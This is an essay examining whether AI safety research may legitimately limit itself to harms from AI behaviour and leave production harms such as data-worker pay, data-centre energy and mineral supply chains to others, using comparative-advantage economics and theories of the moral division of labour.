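# The comparative-advantage defence of a narrow AI safety research mandate

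## What the argument says and what it is about

AI safety is research on how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Its researchers mostly study how systems behave, such as whether a model deceives its users, would help someone build a weapon, or might one day escape human control. Making and running these systems also causes other kinds of harm. People label training data for low pay, data centres use a lot of local power and water, and the hardware requires mined metals. Safety researchers have tended to leave work on these harms to others.

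The comparative-advantage defence is the argument that AI safety research can legitimately have a narrow mandate, one that covers the harms of AI systems' behaviour and leaves out the harms of producing them. On this view, alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, may specialise because they have no special power over supply chains or energy policy and others are better placed to deal with those things. Critics reply that some of these researchers work for the companies that buy the labour, electricity and chips.

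### How AI systems are made, and whom that harms

*The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) divides the supply chain behind OpenAI's ChatGPT into four connected spheres: infrastructure, preparation, deployment and e-waste. Infrastructure begins with mining tantalum, copper, tin, gold and other materials, which go to factories that make chips. Nvidia designs the chips OpenAI uses but does not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The chips go into data centres, and OpenAI first trained ChatGPT in facilities that Microsoft had built for it. When the hardware wears out or is outdated, it becomes e-waste.

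*The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) describes how people help prepare a speech-recognition system. Some record their voices, while others transcribe the recordings and label them for the speaker's mood or for background noise. Once a model is running, workers check its output and sometimes do the task themselves when the algorithm fails. All of this is data work, the paid labelling, rating, writing and moderating of material that companies use to train or test AI systems. Most data workers get their tasks through online platforms that treat them as independent contractors. Tubaro attributes their poor conditions to outsourcing, which lets the AI company benefit from the work without supervising anyone or setting a wage.

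Production harms are the harms that companies and their suppliers do to data workers, people living near data centres or mines, and the climate when they make and run AI systems. Mint's *An AI job boom?* (August 2026) reports interviews with ten data workers in China and Australia. Most did routine tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in pictures for self-driving cars, for as little as A$6 a day. Specialists in rich countries with a doctorate or similar qualification could earn A$400–800 an hour, but such tasks were rare. Ten people are too few to establish a typical wage, and an average would be of little use when pay varies this much.

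Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity but a much larger share in the places where they cluster. *The invisible labour behind 'intelligent' machines*, by Banerjee and Hamza, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that they used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and AI accounts for only part of that. Tubaro cites agency figures showing that they take around a fifth of the metered supply in Ireland and a quarter in the US state of Virginia. *What about the environmental impacts of AI?*, from the volunteer-run guide AISafety.info, puts their worldwide water draw at roughly 0.02% of all the freshwater that people withdraw, and adds that a single site can still strain a neighbouring town.

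Minerals are the hardest part to trace. Muldoon and colleagues note that Nvidia's report for 2023 listed 259 companies as sources of its tantalum, tin and gold. They also cite an estimate that 70% of deposits containing nickel, zinc, cobalt or tungsten lie on the land of Indigenous peoples and peasants, who seldom have much say in what companies like Nvidia order.

Behaviour harms come from what an AI system does, or from what somebody uses it to do. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent causes a behaviour harm, and so does a hiring model that marks down women. Environmental damage can be either a behaviour harm or a production harm. In an explainer on AI and the climate, the London School of Economics (LSE) distinguishes between damage from AI infrastructure and environmental damage from the use of AI. Only the damage from infrastructure is a production harm. If an oil company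 uses a model to find a new field, the resulting emissions are a behaviour harm.

Jobs lost to automation are also a separate matter. An employer replaces a clerk with a model because of what the model can do, while a data labeller suffers from the terms of a job that AI created. *Position* (2025) argues that AI safety should prioritise the future of work. It deals mainly with livelihoods and inequality as AI spreads through the economy, though its call for licences that would pay people for the use of their data in training does concern how AI is produced. One could accept its case on automation and still think that labellers' pay is for others to address. The same person can suffer both harms. The ten interviewees in the Mint article all reported getting less work as AI improved.

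### What alignment researchers do and where they work

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) survey the field's daily work. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, attack them to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and trace the computations inside a model to see how it reaches its answers. Some look for ways people could supervise a system that knows more than they do. In one common training method, people, or a second model in their place, compare a model's answers, and the model is then adjusted towards the preferred ones.

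That method often needs data workers, and Tubaro also counts red-teaming as data work when firms hire people to do it. So some alignment researchers are customers of the data-work industry, and their experiments create part of the demand for human raters, whether or not they can do anything about copper mines.

Alignment researchers work for many kinds of employer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, gathered 1,780 AI safety papers, many of them from the websites of organisations active in the field. These organisations include frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also include non-profits such as Redwood Research, university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the British government's AI Security Institute. Somebody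 at Redwood Research has no vote on what OpenAI pays for labelled data, so any claim about the influence of "alignment researchers" has to take into account where they work.

### The defence in five premises

Nobody seems to have published a full defence of the narrow mandate against the complaint about production harms. Writers mostly take the division of labour for granted. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, lists AI's energy use and carbon footprint among the concerns of AI ethics, a neighbouring field, and refers to "an existing division of labor" between the two without arguing that it is the right one. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe safety and ethics as parallel tracks, with "flaws in production pipelines" on the ethics side, and want to bring the tracks together.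 The AISafety.info page responds to the environmental worry by saying that the impact is small for each user and moderate for the world. If the harms were small, there would be little work to divide. Someone who relies on the comparative-advantage defence, however, can grant that production harms are grave.

The five premises that follow are therefore a reconstruction, and no researcher or lab has put its name to them.

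1. Research effort is scarce. An hour or a grant that goes to one problem does not go to another.
2. Alignment researchers give up more by leaving alignment than other people give up by taking on supply chains, energy or labour conditions.
3. Alignment researchers have no special leverage over those matters, leverage being the change in an outcome that a person or group can bring about for a given effort.
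4. Other people already deal with production harms, or will.
5. Under these conditions, specialising in behaviour harms is legitimate.

The defence takes its name from Premise 2. In economics, a person has a comparative advantage at a task if she can do it at a lower opportunity cost than someone else, whether or not she does it better. An outstanding alignment researcher might also be better at labour inspection than the inspectors are. According to the argument, she should still work on alignment as long as she would have to give up more other work than an inspector would for each improvement in working conditions.

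That comparison depends on leverage as well as skill. Suppose a researcher could raise the pay of a thousand labellers by spending a week arguing with her company's purchasing department. She would give up very little alignment research for a large gain, and she might have the comparative advantage in that task. If premise 3 fails for someone, premise 2 is doubtful for that person too.

Whether others are dealing with production harms is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Data workers have organised, for example in Kenya's Data Labelers Association, whose founding president, Joan Kinyua, made its case in a 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. In the United States, AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers low wages, unpaid training time and the absence of mental-health protection. AWU is a union of workers at Google's parent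 company, so even here the "others" are partly insiders. Yet the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) places environmental and labour protections "at the edges" of AI governance worldwide. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a literature review, concludes that researchers have largely overlooked the social effects of upstream supply chains. A few campaigns and reports fall well short of covering production harms, so premise 4 depends heavily on the words "or will".

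Another worry is that a narrow mandate might weaken the efforts it relies on. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* warns that a "safe AI" agenda could displace challenges to data extraction and the exploitation of labour, and leave activists with little to demand beyond audits and risk assessments. Häggström reports two preliminary studies that suggest otherwise. In one, AI ethics appeared to gain attention and resources during 2023, when fears of AI catastrophe were prominent in the news. In the other, an experiment, people who were first exposed to safety concerns gave more support to work on ethical concerns. He calls neither study conclusive, and both concern AI ethics as a whole, of which production harms are a small part.

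Premise 5 is a fairly modest moral claim. It permits specialising but does not require it, so it would not be wrong for a researcher to spend her Fridays on the working conditions of data workers.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would reject the argument at an earlier step, the definition of the field. They count a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, and they mention environmental damage and harm to workers in the data pipeline as things a safety evaluation might assess. They think projects should then compete on how much harm each would prevent. Some worry that catastrophic risks might then get less attention, but they reply that work on those risks would still come first wherever it had the most merit. However, comparative advantage concerns who should do each job, which a ranking of the jobs doesn't settle. A defender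 could accept their definition, agree that data labellers' pay is an AI safety problem, and still want labour specialists to work on it.

### The reply about insiders

The most direct objection is to premise 3. An insider is someone employed by a frontier lab or by the technology company that owns or supplies it. Critics hold that insiders have unusual influence over procurement, which covers buying labour, electricity, hardware and services and setting terms for suppliers. For example, insiders can find out who the suppliers are, which outsiders often cannot. According to Muldoon and colleagues, many companies treat the identity of their suppliers as a strategic secret, and the workers in the Mint article often had no way of knowing which company they were labelling for.

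Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, an October 2026 report on the brokers who recruit professionals to train AI models, describes a freelance communications expert who worked through a broker on a contract for a leading AI lab. During the contract, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and assignments that ran over the new limit went unpaid. This is one anonymous account, but somebody on the client's side chose that limit, and a colleague could in principle have objected.

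But working close to a decision doesn't give someone a say in it. An interpretability researcher may sit two floors above the purchasing department and never hear what it buys. The lab's bargaining power also varies along the supply chain. Nvidia holds an estimated 80–95% of the market for top-end AI chips, according to figures cited by Muldoon and colleagues, so even a lab's chief executive is poorly placed to dictate where Nvidia gets its tantalum. The lab has more power over the firms that supply data workers, because it is an important customer and could go elsewhere. So the reply may well succeed for data work and fail for minerals.

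### Who holds the mandate

The argument's strength also depends heavily on whose remit is in question. Its premises are most plausible for an individual researcher. She has one career and training that took years, and if she works at a university or a non-profit, she has no supplier to pressure except the platform where she recruits raters. A researcher inside a frontier lab is in a different position if the critics are right about insiders, but even she can say that her time is limited and that someone else could raise the matter.

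The field as a whole and its funders cannot reason in quite that way. A foundation can hire a labour economist instead of retraining an interpretability researcher. Doing so uses money that might otherwise have paid for more alignment work, but the long training of alignment researchers hardly affects the trade-off. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask safety funders to be open to research that makes no claim to reduce catastrophic risk, and a funder who refuses needs a better reason than the skills of its present grantees. The field also decides which problems it covers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when two communities divide the labour cleanly, as in "you handle fairness, we handle alignment", problems that sit between them can be neglected.

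At a company that trains models, managers set the safety team's remit, and the company itself buys the data work, power and chips. The "others" of premise 4 should therefore be, first of all, the team's colleagues, and the team can ask whether anyone at the company looks after the conditions of its data workers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think labs should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams at all. A company could reasonably disagree and keep its alignment researchers on alignment, provided that another team is responsible for the suppliers' terms. If no other team is, the company cannot justify the narrow remit by pointing to a union in Nairobi, because the union does not write the contracts.

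## The economic theory: when comparative advantage recommends specialising

The defence depends on whether alignment researchers would give up more by working on production harms than other people would. Economists have made this kind of comparison since 1817, when David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* explained why a country might import something that it could make at home with less labour.

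### Ricardo's cloth and wine

Ricardo's chapter *On Foreign Trade* compares England with Portugal. In England, a certain quantity of cloth takes 100 men a year to make, and a certain quantity of wine takes 120. Portugal can make the same quantities with 90 men for the cloth and 80 for the wine. Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods because it needs less labour to make each.

If each country makes one lot of cloth and one lot of wine, the four lots take 390 men. If England makes both lots of cloth and Portugal makes both lots of wine, the same four lots take 360. The saving comes from the difference in opportunity cost. Portugal gives up 1.125 lots of wine for every lot of cloth it makes (90 divided by 80), while England gives up 0.83 (100 divided by 120). England therefore has a comparative advantage in cloth, even though it needs more men than Portugal to make each lot.

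Ricardo applied the idea to people in a footnote. One man is better than another at making both hats and shoes, by a fifth for hats and a third for shoes. Ricardo thought both men would gain if the better man made only shoes and the other made hats.

Ricardo's argument about countries assumes that capital and labour do not move freely between them. If they did, he thought, it would be best to make both the wine and the cloth in Portugal. England's cloth industry has a place only because owners dislike sending their capital abroad. The economist Roy Ruffin calls this immobility the key assumption. It holds well for a researcher's training, which she cannot hand to somebody else, but much less well for a foundation's money.

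### An insider who is twice as good at reform

Suppose an insider at a frontier lab and an outside advocate for data workers can each spend a year on either alignment or procurement reform. Procurement reform here means getting the lab to buy labour, power and hardware on better terms. The numbers are invented.

| Person | Alignment per year | Reform per year | Alignment given up per unit of reform |
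|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Advocate | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

The insider is twice as good at reform as the advocate, but she gives up five times as much alignment for each unit of it. If she does alignment and the advocate does reform, they produce 10 units of alignment and 4 of reform. If they swap, they produce 1 and 8. The swap gains 4 units of reform and loses 9 of alignment, so the advocate should do the reform unless a unit of reform is worth more than 2.25 units of alignment.

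Critics therefore can't refute the defence just by showing that insiders have unusual influence. They would have to show that the insider's lead over outsiders is greater in reform than in alignment. In this example, the insider is ten times as productive as the advocate at alignment, so she would need to achieve more than 40 units of reform a year to have the comparative advantage in reform. That could happen if she could change a large contract just by speaking up.

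On the other hand, most union organisers could do no useful alignment research. Their opportunity cost of working on reform, measured in alignment research, is therefore zero, so the insider can never have the comparative advantage in reform, however much influence she has. This makes premise 2 of the defence almost too easy to satisfy. A fairer comparison would include the other work an organiser would give up, such as campaigning for warehouse workers.

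Comparative advantage determines the order in which people should move to reform, with the advocate going before the insider, but not how many of them should move. Suppose that a unit of reform does as much good as two units of alignment. The insider's 8 units of reform are then worth 16 units of alignment, more than the 10 she produces now, so she should join the advocate. In this simple model, the same holds whenever a unit of reform is worth more than 1.25 units of alignment. A person without the comparative advantage in a job can still be right to take it when there is enough valuable work for her and the person who has that advantage.

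Ben West talked to people considering work at the Centre for Effective Altruism and found that some thought about the supply of labour but overlooked the demand for it. In *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, he describes people who say they are the best in the world at optimising their employer's obscure database and conclude that they should keep doing it. The world may have more use for a mediocre graphic designer at a good organisation than for a superb database optimiser elsewhere. West adds that people rarely know who else could do a job, and he has found that the theory leads people astray more often than it helps.

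An alignment researcher could make the same mistake by reasoning, "I am very good at interpretability, so I should leave data work to others." An argument from comparative advantage would also have to consider what the others would give up and how much the work is needed.

### Carlie and Dave

Benjamin Todd examined the idea more formally in *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (2018), published by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do a lot of good. In his example, Carlie and Dave can each go into research or outreach, and the numbers measure how much good each would do.

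| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both Carlie and Dave, they should both work there, for a total of 11, and comparative advantage is irrelevant. Todd then supposes that each field needs only one person and a second would add nothing. With Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, the total is 8; with the roles swapped, it is 6. Dave should therefore do research, even though he is worse at it than Carlie and would do four times as much good in outreach if that post were free.

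Todd's version differs a little from Ricardo's. Carlie gives up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research, and Dave gives up 4, so Carlie has the comparative advantage in research by Ricardo's measure. Todd gets the opposite answer because each person has to fill a whole post. Carlie would lose 5 units by moving to research, and Dave would lose only 3.

The answer can also depend on how the two kinds of work combine. In an appendix, Todd multiplies research by outreach, so that either is worthless without the other. He finds that Dave should still do research, by 7 to 6, but he has changed Dave's outreach score from 4 to 3. With the original 4, the comparison is 7 to 8, and Carlie should do the research. For the insider and the advocate, though, it is better for her to work on alignment and him on reform whether one adds or multiplies their outputs.

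Todd concludes that comparative advantage is most likely to change what somebody should do under three conditions:

- Returns diminish, so that each extra person in a role adds less than the one before, or roles are complementary, so that each is worth more when the other is done well.
- Other people are responsive, meaning that they change what they do in answer to one's own choice.
- The skills people have are a poor match for the work that needs doing.

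Returns probably diminish in both alignment and reform, because people tend to make the easiest gains first. Todd adds, however, that in a large population one more worker hardly changes the value of the next, so comparative advantage may matter more within a small team than across a whole movement.

The condition about skills can work against the narrow mandate. Todd imagines a community that needs equal numbers of researchers and operations staff, but 70% of its members are better suited to research, so some of them should go into operations anyway. A lab with a hundred machine-learning researchers and nobody who understands labour conditions has a similar mismatch. If it can't hire a specialist, it should look for the researcher who would give up least by moving, who is unlikely to be its best. An insider who produced 2 units of alignment a year instead of 10, but still 8 of reform, would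 give up the same amount of alignment per unit of reform as the advocate. The defence is therefore much stronger for outstanding alignment researchers than for average ones at the same lab.

### Whether the two groups respond to each other

Responsiveness is the condition most in doubt. Todd shows why it matters by supposing that Dave will go into outreach whatever Carlie does. If Carlie also chooses outreach, she adds nothing, and if she chooses research, she adds 2 units, so she should do research. The ideal division of labour no longer helps her decide, because Dave won't do his part. She should do whatever adds most given what he will do, which economists call deciding at the margin.

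In a market, people respond to prices. A comment under West's post quotes an example from Greg Mankiw's economics textbook. The basketball player LeBron James can mow his lawn in two hours, or use that time to film an advertisement for $30,000. His neighbour Kaitlyn would take four hours to mow it, in which she could otherwise earn $50 at McDonald's. Kaitlyn has the comparative advantage in mowing. LeBron can leave the lawn to her because he can pay her, and any price between $50 and $30,000 leaves both better off.

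An insider who turns down reform work has not usually paid anyone else to do it. If a well-paid researcher gave money to a data workers' association, she would be in much the same position as LeBron. Otherwise, she has to rely on other people noticing the gap and choosing to fill it.

Todd says that for a community to be responsive, information about what is needed has to reach people, they have to be willing to act on it, and they have to agree roughly on what is best. Alignment researchers and labour advocates seem unlikely to meet any of these conditions together. An organiser in Nairobi has no obvious way of learning that a researcher in San Francisco has decided against working on labellers' pay, and would be unlikely to change his plans if he did, since he probably never expected her help. The two may also disagree about whether labellers' pay or the loss of human control over AI is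 more urgent. Energy campaigners have even less connection to alignment researchers, because their work covers every industry that uses electricity. Publication records give some evidence on whether the research communities work together, but they contain little about unions' decisions.

The comparative-advantage defence works best where one person's choice affects what another does, as it can inside a company. A manager can assign one person to alignment and another to suppliers' terms, and if the first changes jobs, the manager can move the second. Two colleagues who know each other's work can do much the same. Todd gives an example from his own organisation, which had to choose between him and a man called Matt as chief executive. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more to donate to it, so Todd took the job.

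80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* describes when it is reasonable to treat other people's choices as fixed. If all the other donors to a field give out of emotional attachment, a new donor can predict where their money will go and fund the best project left without support. An alignment researcher can reason about advocates in the same way. If they will press for procurement reform whatever she does, she needs to ask what her help would add. If they will work on something else whatever she does, no reform will happen without her, and she has to compare the good she could do by pressing for it with the good she does in alignment. Either way she may well decide to stay in alignment, but she can't justify that by saying that her staying out will lead somebody better placed to step in.

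This affects premise 4, that other people already deal with production harms or will. The work others already do doesn't depend on her. If "will" means that others will take up the work because she isn't doing it, there is little reason to expect this outside her own company.

### Why a little of both can beat full specialisation

So far the insider has had to choose one job for the whole year. In practice she could divide her time, and the first hours she spent on reform would probably achieve the most. She might begin by asking why a contract pays nothing for training time, and only later take on a dispute that lasts months.

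Suppose that a share t of her year spent on reform yields 8√t units of it, and the rest of the year yields 10(1 − t) units of alignment. A full year of either still produces 8 or 10 units. If a unit of each does the same amount of good, the total is

8√t + 10(1 − t).

Spending slightly more time on reform increases the total at a rate of 4/√t and reduces it at a rate of 10. The two rates are equal when √t is 0.4, so t is 0.16, and she should spend 320 hours of a 2,000-hour year on reform. The total is then 11.6, compared with 10 if she works only on alignment, so some reform work is worthwhile even though she has no comparative advantage in it.

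The best share of her time to spend on reform falls sharply if a unit of alignment does more good than a unit of reform. If it does k times as much good, that share is 0.16 divided by k squared.

| How much more a unit of alignment counts | Best time on reform in a 2,000-hour year |
|---|---|
| Equally | 320 hours |
| 2 times | 80 hours |
| 10 times | about 3 hours |
| 100 times | about 2 minutes |

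Two minutes a year is practically full specialisation. The model exaggerates the case for spending so little time on reform, because the square root makes the first moments almost infinitely productive. In practice, the insider would first have to find out who signs the contracts and what is in them. In this model, reform is worth starting only if that preparation takes no longer than the time worth spending on reform afterwards. If alignment counts ten times as much, the limit is about three hours, which may not be enough to learn how her company buys data work. If it isn't, she would do better to spend no time on reform.

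How the insider should divide her time also depends on what other people have done. If advocates have already made the easy gains, equivalent to 320 hours of her time, she should spend all her time on alignment, even with equal weights. An advocate half as effective as she is could make those gains in 640 hours. If nobody has made them, in the model she should again spend 320 hours on advocacy.

The case for full specialisation therefore rests largely on a claim about how much harm a unit of each kind of work prevents. Someone who thinks that alignment research appreciably lowers the risk of human extinction might well weight it at more than 100. Someone who doubts that current alignment research does much good would choose a far lower weight, even if she agreed that extinction is the worst thing that could happen.

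Estimates of this sort are very uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores problems on a scale where every two points mean a tenfold difference in how much good extra work does. The organisation is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another when they are at least four points apart (a hundredfold difference), and it treats three points or fewer as a close call. Some of its scores imply that work on one problem does 10,000 times as much good as work on another, but it doesn't believe the real differences are that large. A defender of the narrow mandate who needs a factor of 100 is therefore relying on a difference that can exist but is only just large enough for a careful scorer to trust.

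### Work that outsiders cannot replace

In the model with advocates, an hour of the advocate's time could replace half an hour of the insider's. For some reforms, however, no amount of outside work can replace the insider's. An advocate may not know which labelling firm a lab uses, and even if he does, he cannot rewrite their contract, because somebody at the lab has to agree to the new terms.

Economists would call the two kinds of work complementary. If the result is the insider's contribution multiplied by the advocate's, as in Todd's appendix, then a campaign with no help from inside achieves nothing, however many people join it. The first small contribution from an insider can be worth a great deal. Comparing opportunity costs no longer shows who should do the reform, because the reform needs both people.

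But the insider may not have to contribute much. *Doing good together* gives the example of two donors who each know one charity well and swap what they know, so that both make better decisions. An insider might similarly spend an hour explaining to an advocate how her company chooses its suppliers, as far as her employment contract allows, and then go back to alignment. She could still specialise, but not so completely that she refused to spend that hour.

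It also matters which insider has the information or the power to agree to a request. For most contracts that will be a purchasing manager or an executive, and an alignment researcher can only pass the request on. The clearest exception is a study for which her own team hires raters. She may then choose the platform, the rate of pay and the time allowed for each task, and no advocate can make those choices for her. Setting fair terms may take an afternoon and use some of the research budget, and both are opportunity costs.

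### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

People sometimes defend a choice of problem by saying that little can be done about the alternatives. That is an argument about tractability, and it is easy to confuse with comparative advantage. The 80,000 Hours framework estimates the value of extra work on a problem from three quantities. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives. The three multiply:

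good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars).

Suppose that solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, and that doubling the resources spent on it would solve a tenth of it. If the problem now receives $10 million a year, an extra $1 million is a 10% increase. If the gains are proportional, that solves about 1% of the problem and does 10 units of good. If the problem already received $100 million a year, the same $1 million would be a 1% increase and do 1 unit of good.

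Tractability varies a lot. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* suggests that doubling the resources spent on a problem might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, and about 1% where it is slow.

Comparative advantage concerns who should work on a problem, which is a separate question from how tractable the problem is. Making data centres pay for new power lines may be tractable for governments even if an alignment researcher has no leverage over it. Conversely, the conditions of data workers across the world may be very hard to improve, even if one insider can easily lengthen the time allowed on one contract.

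The two arguments also lead to different conclusions. If nobody could do much about a harm, specialists would be wasting their time on it too. The comparative-advantage defence assumes that production harms are tractable for somebody. A defender who falls back on calling these harms hopeless gives up the claim that others should deal with them.

Neglectedness bears on premise 4. If many capable people are already working on production harms, the premise is true and an extra hour from an alignment researcher probably adds little. If hardly anyone is, the premise fails and her hour is probably worth more, so evidence of neglect weakens the defence in two ways. That evidence is not conclusive, since people may neglect a problem because it is too hard. An essay called *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives this factor too much weight. The EA Forum's reference page *ITN framework*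 says the framework suits problems with diminishing returns. For other problems, it points to a later version by Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder, which allows for cases where existing work leaves the value of further work unchanged or increases it. Reform could be such a case if the first lab to publish its suppliers' terms made it easier to press the next.

The assessment also depends a lot on how one describes the problem. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria, for example, scores better than global health as a whole. If a defender of the narrow mandate asks what alignment researchers can do about "supply chains" or "energy policy", the answer will be discouraging. It will be much better if a critic asks what they can do about the pay of the raters in their own experiments. Both answers can be correct, but being able to improve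 raters' pay gives researchers little reason to take up mining policy.

### A larger total and who shares in it

The theory gives a definite answer once someone has filled in the four outputs in the insider's table and the relative value of alignment and reform. Even without data, it can expose bad arguments, such as inferring "she should do it" from "she has more influence". But the outputs are facts about particular people and companies, and the relative value is partly a moral judgement. Ricardo could count men and years of labour, but there is no agreed unit for comparing a labeller's wages with a lower chance of catastrophe.

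Both countries in Ricardo's example also gain. England trades cloth for wine, and either country can refuse the exchange. The defence relies on the total good done by alignment and reform, which can rise while the people who suffer production harms get nothing in return. A labeller on A$6 a day benefits from safer AI only as everyone else does, and nobody asked her whether she would accept that instead of better pay. Whether the lab owes her something anyway depends on duties unrelated to efficiency.

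## The ethical theory: when leaving a harm to others is legitimate

An efficient division of labour can still wrong somebody. A surgeon saves more lives if she leaves the hospital's accounts to the accountants, but that doesn't entitle her to leave her own cleaner unpaid. Premise 5 of the comparative-advantage defence is that specialising in behaviour harms is legitimate, and showing that it does more good overall is not enough to establish this. A defender also has to show that the people who suffer production harms would have no justified complaint against the researchers who left those harms to others.

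### Kitcher's chemists

Researchers often serve their community best by trying different approaches. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or they can guess at the structure and build models. They all agree that an individual has a better chance with X-rays, so they all choose X-rays. Only model-building would have solved the problem, so they are still working on it.

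To find out how many chemists should try each method, Kitcher assumes, in one version of the model, that n of them succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra staff help. If N chemists are available and the two methods can't both work, the best number for the more promising method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k.

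As an invented example, suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.1, and p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building. If everyone uses X-rays, the community has a 52% chance of success. If 13 use X-rays and 7 build models, it has a 59% chance, because the last few chemists to join a crowded method add little to its chance of success.

The chemists don't have to be selfless to spread out across methods. Suppose each wants a prize, and everybody using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A chemist in a large group may then do better by joining a small one. With the same numbers, the chemists would settle at 18 on one method and 2 on the other, which gives the community a 56% chance of success.

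Kitcher's argument helps the defence in one respect, by showing that a conscientious researcher can judge her work by what the whole community needs, even if that means neglecting an approach she thinks more promising. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of Kitcher's and later models, attributes many of the benefits of dividing the labour to differences among the researchers themselves. That is a reason to keep interpretability specialists and labour economists distinct instead of training everyone in a bit of both.

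But Kitcher's two methods are rival ways of solving one problem, so everybody benefits if either succeeds. Interpretability and labellers' pay are separate problems, and solving one doesn't solve the other. Kitcher only sketches the wider question at the end of his paper. A society would have to decide how much to spend on knowledge, given its other aims, then divide that among fields, and then among the methods within each field. He thinks it would be very surprising if the existing structures of science turned out to be the best. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that whether a community reaches a good distribution depends on its institutions as well as on an invisible hand. So a researcher can't rely on Kitcher to show that the present boundaries of AI safety are the right ones.

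The two cases also differ morally. If Kitcher's chemists divide their work badly, they all wait longer for an answer they all want. But when alignment researchers neglect data work, most of the harm falls on people outside their community.

### Institutions that carry duties for individuals

Political philosophers have their own version of the division of labour. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls applied his principles of justice first to a society's "basic structure", meaning its main political and economic institutions. If tax law, courts and schools keep the background conditions fair, people can pursue their own projects within the rules without working out how each choice affects the distribution of income. Nagel, in *Rawls and Liberalism*, explains that Rawls judges all these institutions by a common standard. Nagel himself was interested in the conflict each person faces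 between caring about everybody's welfare and leading their own life. Good institutions ease that conflict by doing much of what impartial concern demands.

In a symposium with Munoz-Dardé, Samuel Scheffler describes the division of moral labour as a strategy for accommodating diverse values that lets the norms of personal morality differ from the principles of justice that govern institutions. He denies that this excuses economic self-interest.

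An alignment researcher could argue the same way. She pays her taxes and obeys the law, and in return labour inspectors and environmental regulators deal with production harms while she works on alignment. This argument gives her more freedom than comparative advantage does. Even if she had the lowest opportunity cost of anyone who could work on procurement reform, she would still be entitled to do something else with her life.

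However, the argument depends on institutions that exist and work. Rawls thought that people have a duty to help establish just arrangements that don't yet exist, at least when the burden on them isn't too great. He also had a single society in mind, but a labeller in Nairobi may work through a platform for a client in San Francisco, and no one government has authority over all three. As an independent contractor, she may also fall outside much of existing labour law. McKeown's *Individuals as Agents of Justice* criticises the tendency to leave justice to the state and argues that individuals have a responsibility to take part in global civil society.

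The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a different difficulty by arguing that a just society depends on the choices people make within its rules as well as on the rules. A lab could comply with every labour law and still choose a supplier that offers its workers the least the law allows. A researcher who relies on institutions to protect data workers would have to explain why her employer's choices don't matter.

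### Who acts when the lifeguard fails

Robert Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, explains how a duty that everyone shares can become one person's job. In his example, a swimmer is drowning in front of hundreds of people. If they all rush in, they will get in each other's way and more people may drown. If the beach has a lifeguard, the rescue falls to her, and the others should almost always keep out of her way. Goodin thinks doctors' duties to their patients and states' duties to their citizens are likewise general duties that a community has assigned to particular agents so that somebody carries them out well.

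Specialisation is one of Goodin's reasons for assigning duties, so his theory supports a narrow mandate wherever someone else is in charge of production harms. But in his view, a lifeguard's responsibility comes entirely from her appointment. Her strong swimming was a reason to appoint her, but an equally strong swimmer who happens to be on the beach doesn't have the same responsibility. The defence tends to omit this requirement for an appointment. A labour organiser may be much better than an alignment researcher at improving data workers' pay, but that doesn't mean anyone has made the organiser responsible for doing so.

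Goodin allows that custom or historical accident can assign responsibilities, so a defender could cite the customary division between AI ethics and AI safety. But an assignment has to settle both who is responsible and what they must do. Ethics researchers have taken on the study of data work, but nobody has given them authority over a lab's contracts. Goodin also insists that responsible agents need enough resources for the job. If a lab counts on a small labellers' association to protect the people who rate its models' answers, it should at least help the association, for instance by telling it which suppliers the lab uses.

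The theory is most useful for cases where the assigned agent fails. Goodin describes a hospital patient whom no doctor is treating because of a clerical error. The patient becomes the responsibility of all the hospital's doctors, though not of any one of them in particular. Similarly, if nobody looks after the conditions of a lab's data workers, the responsibility falls on everyone who shared the original duty. This would not mean that a particular interpretability researcher has to drop her work.

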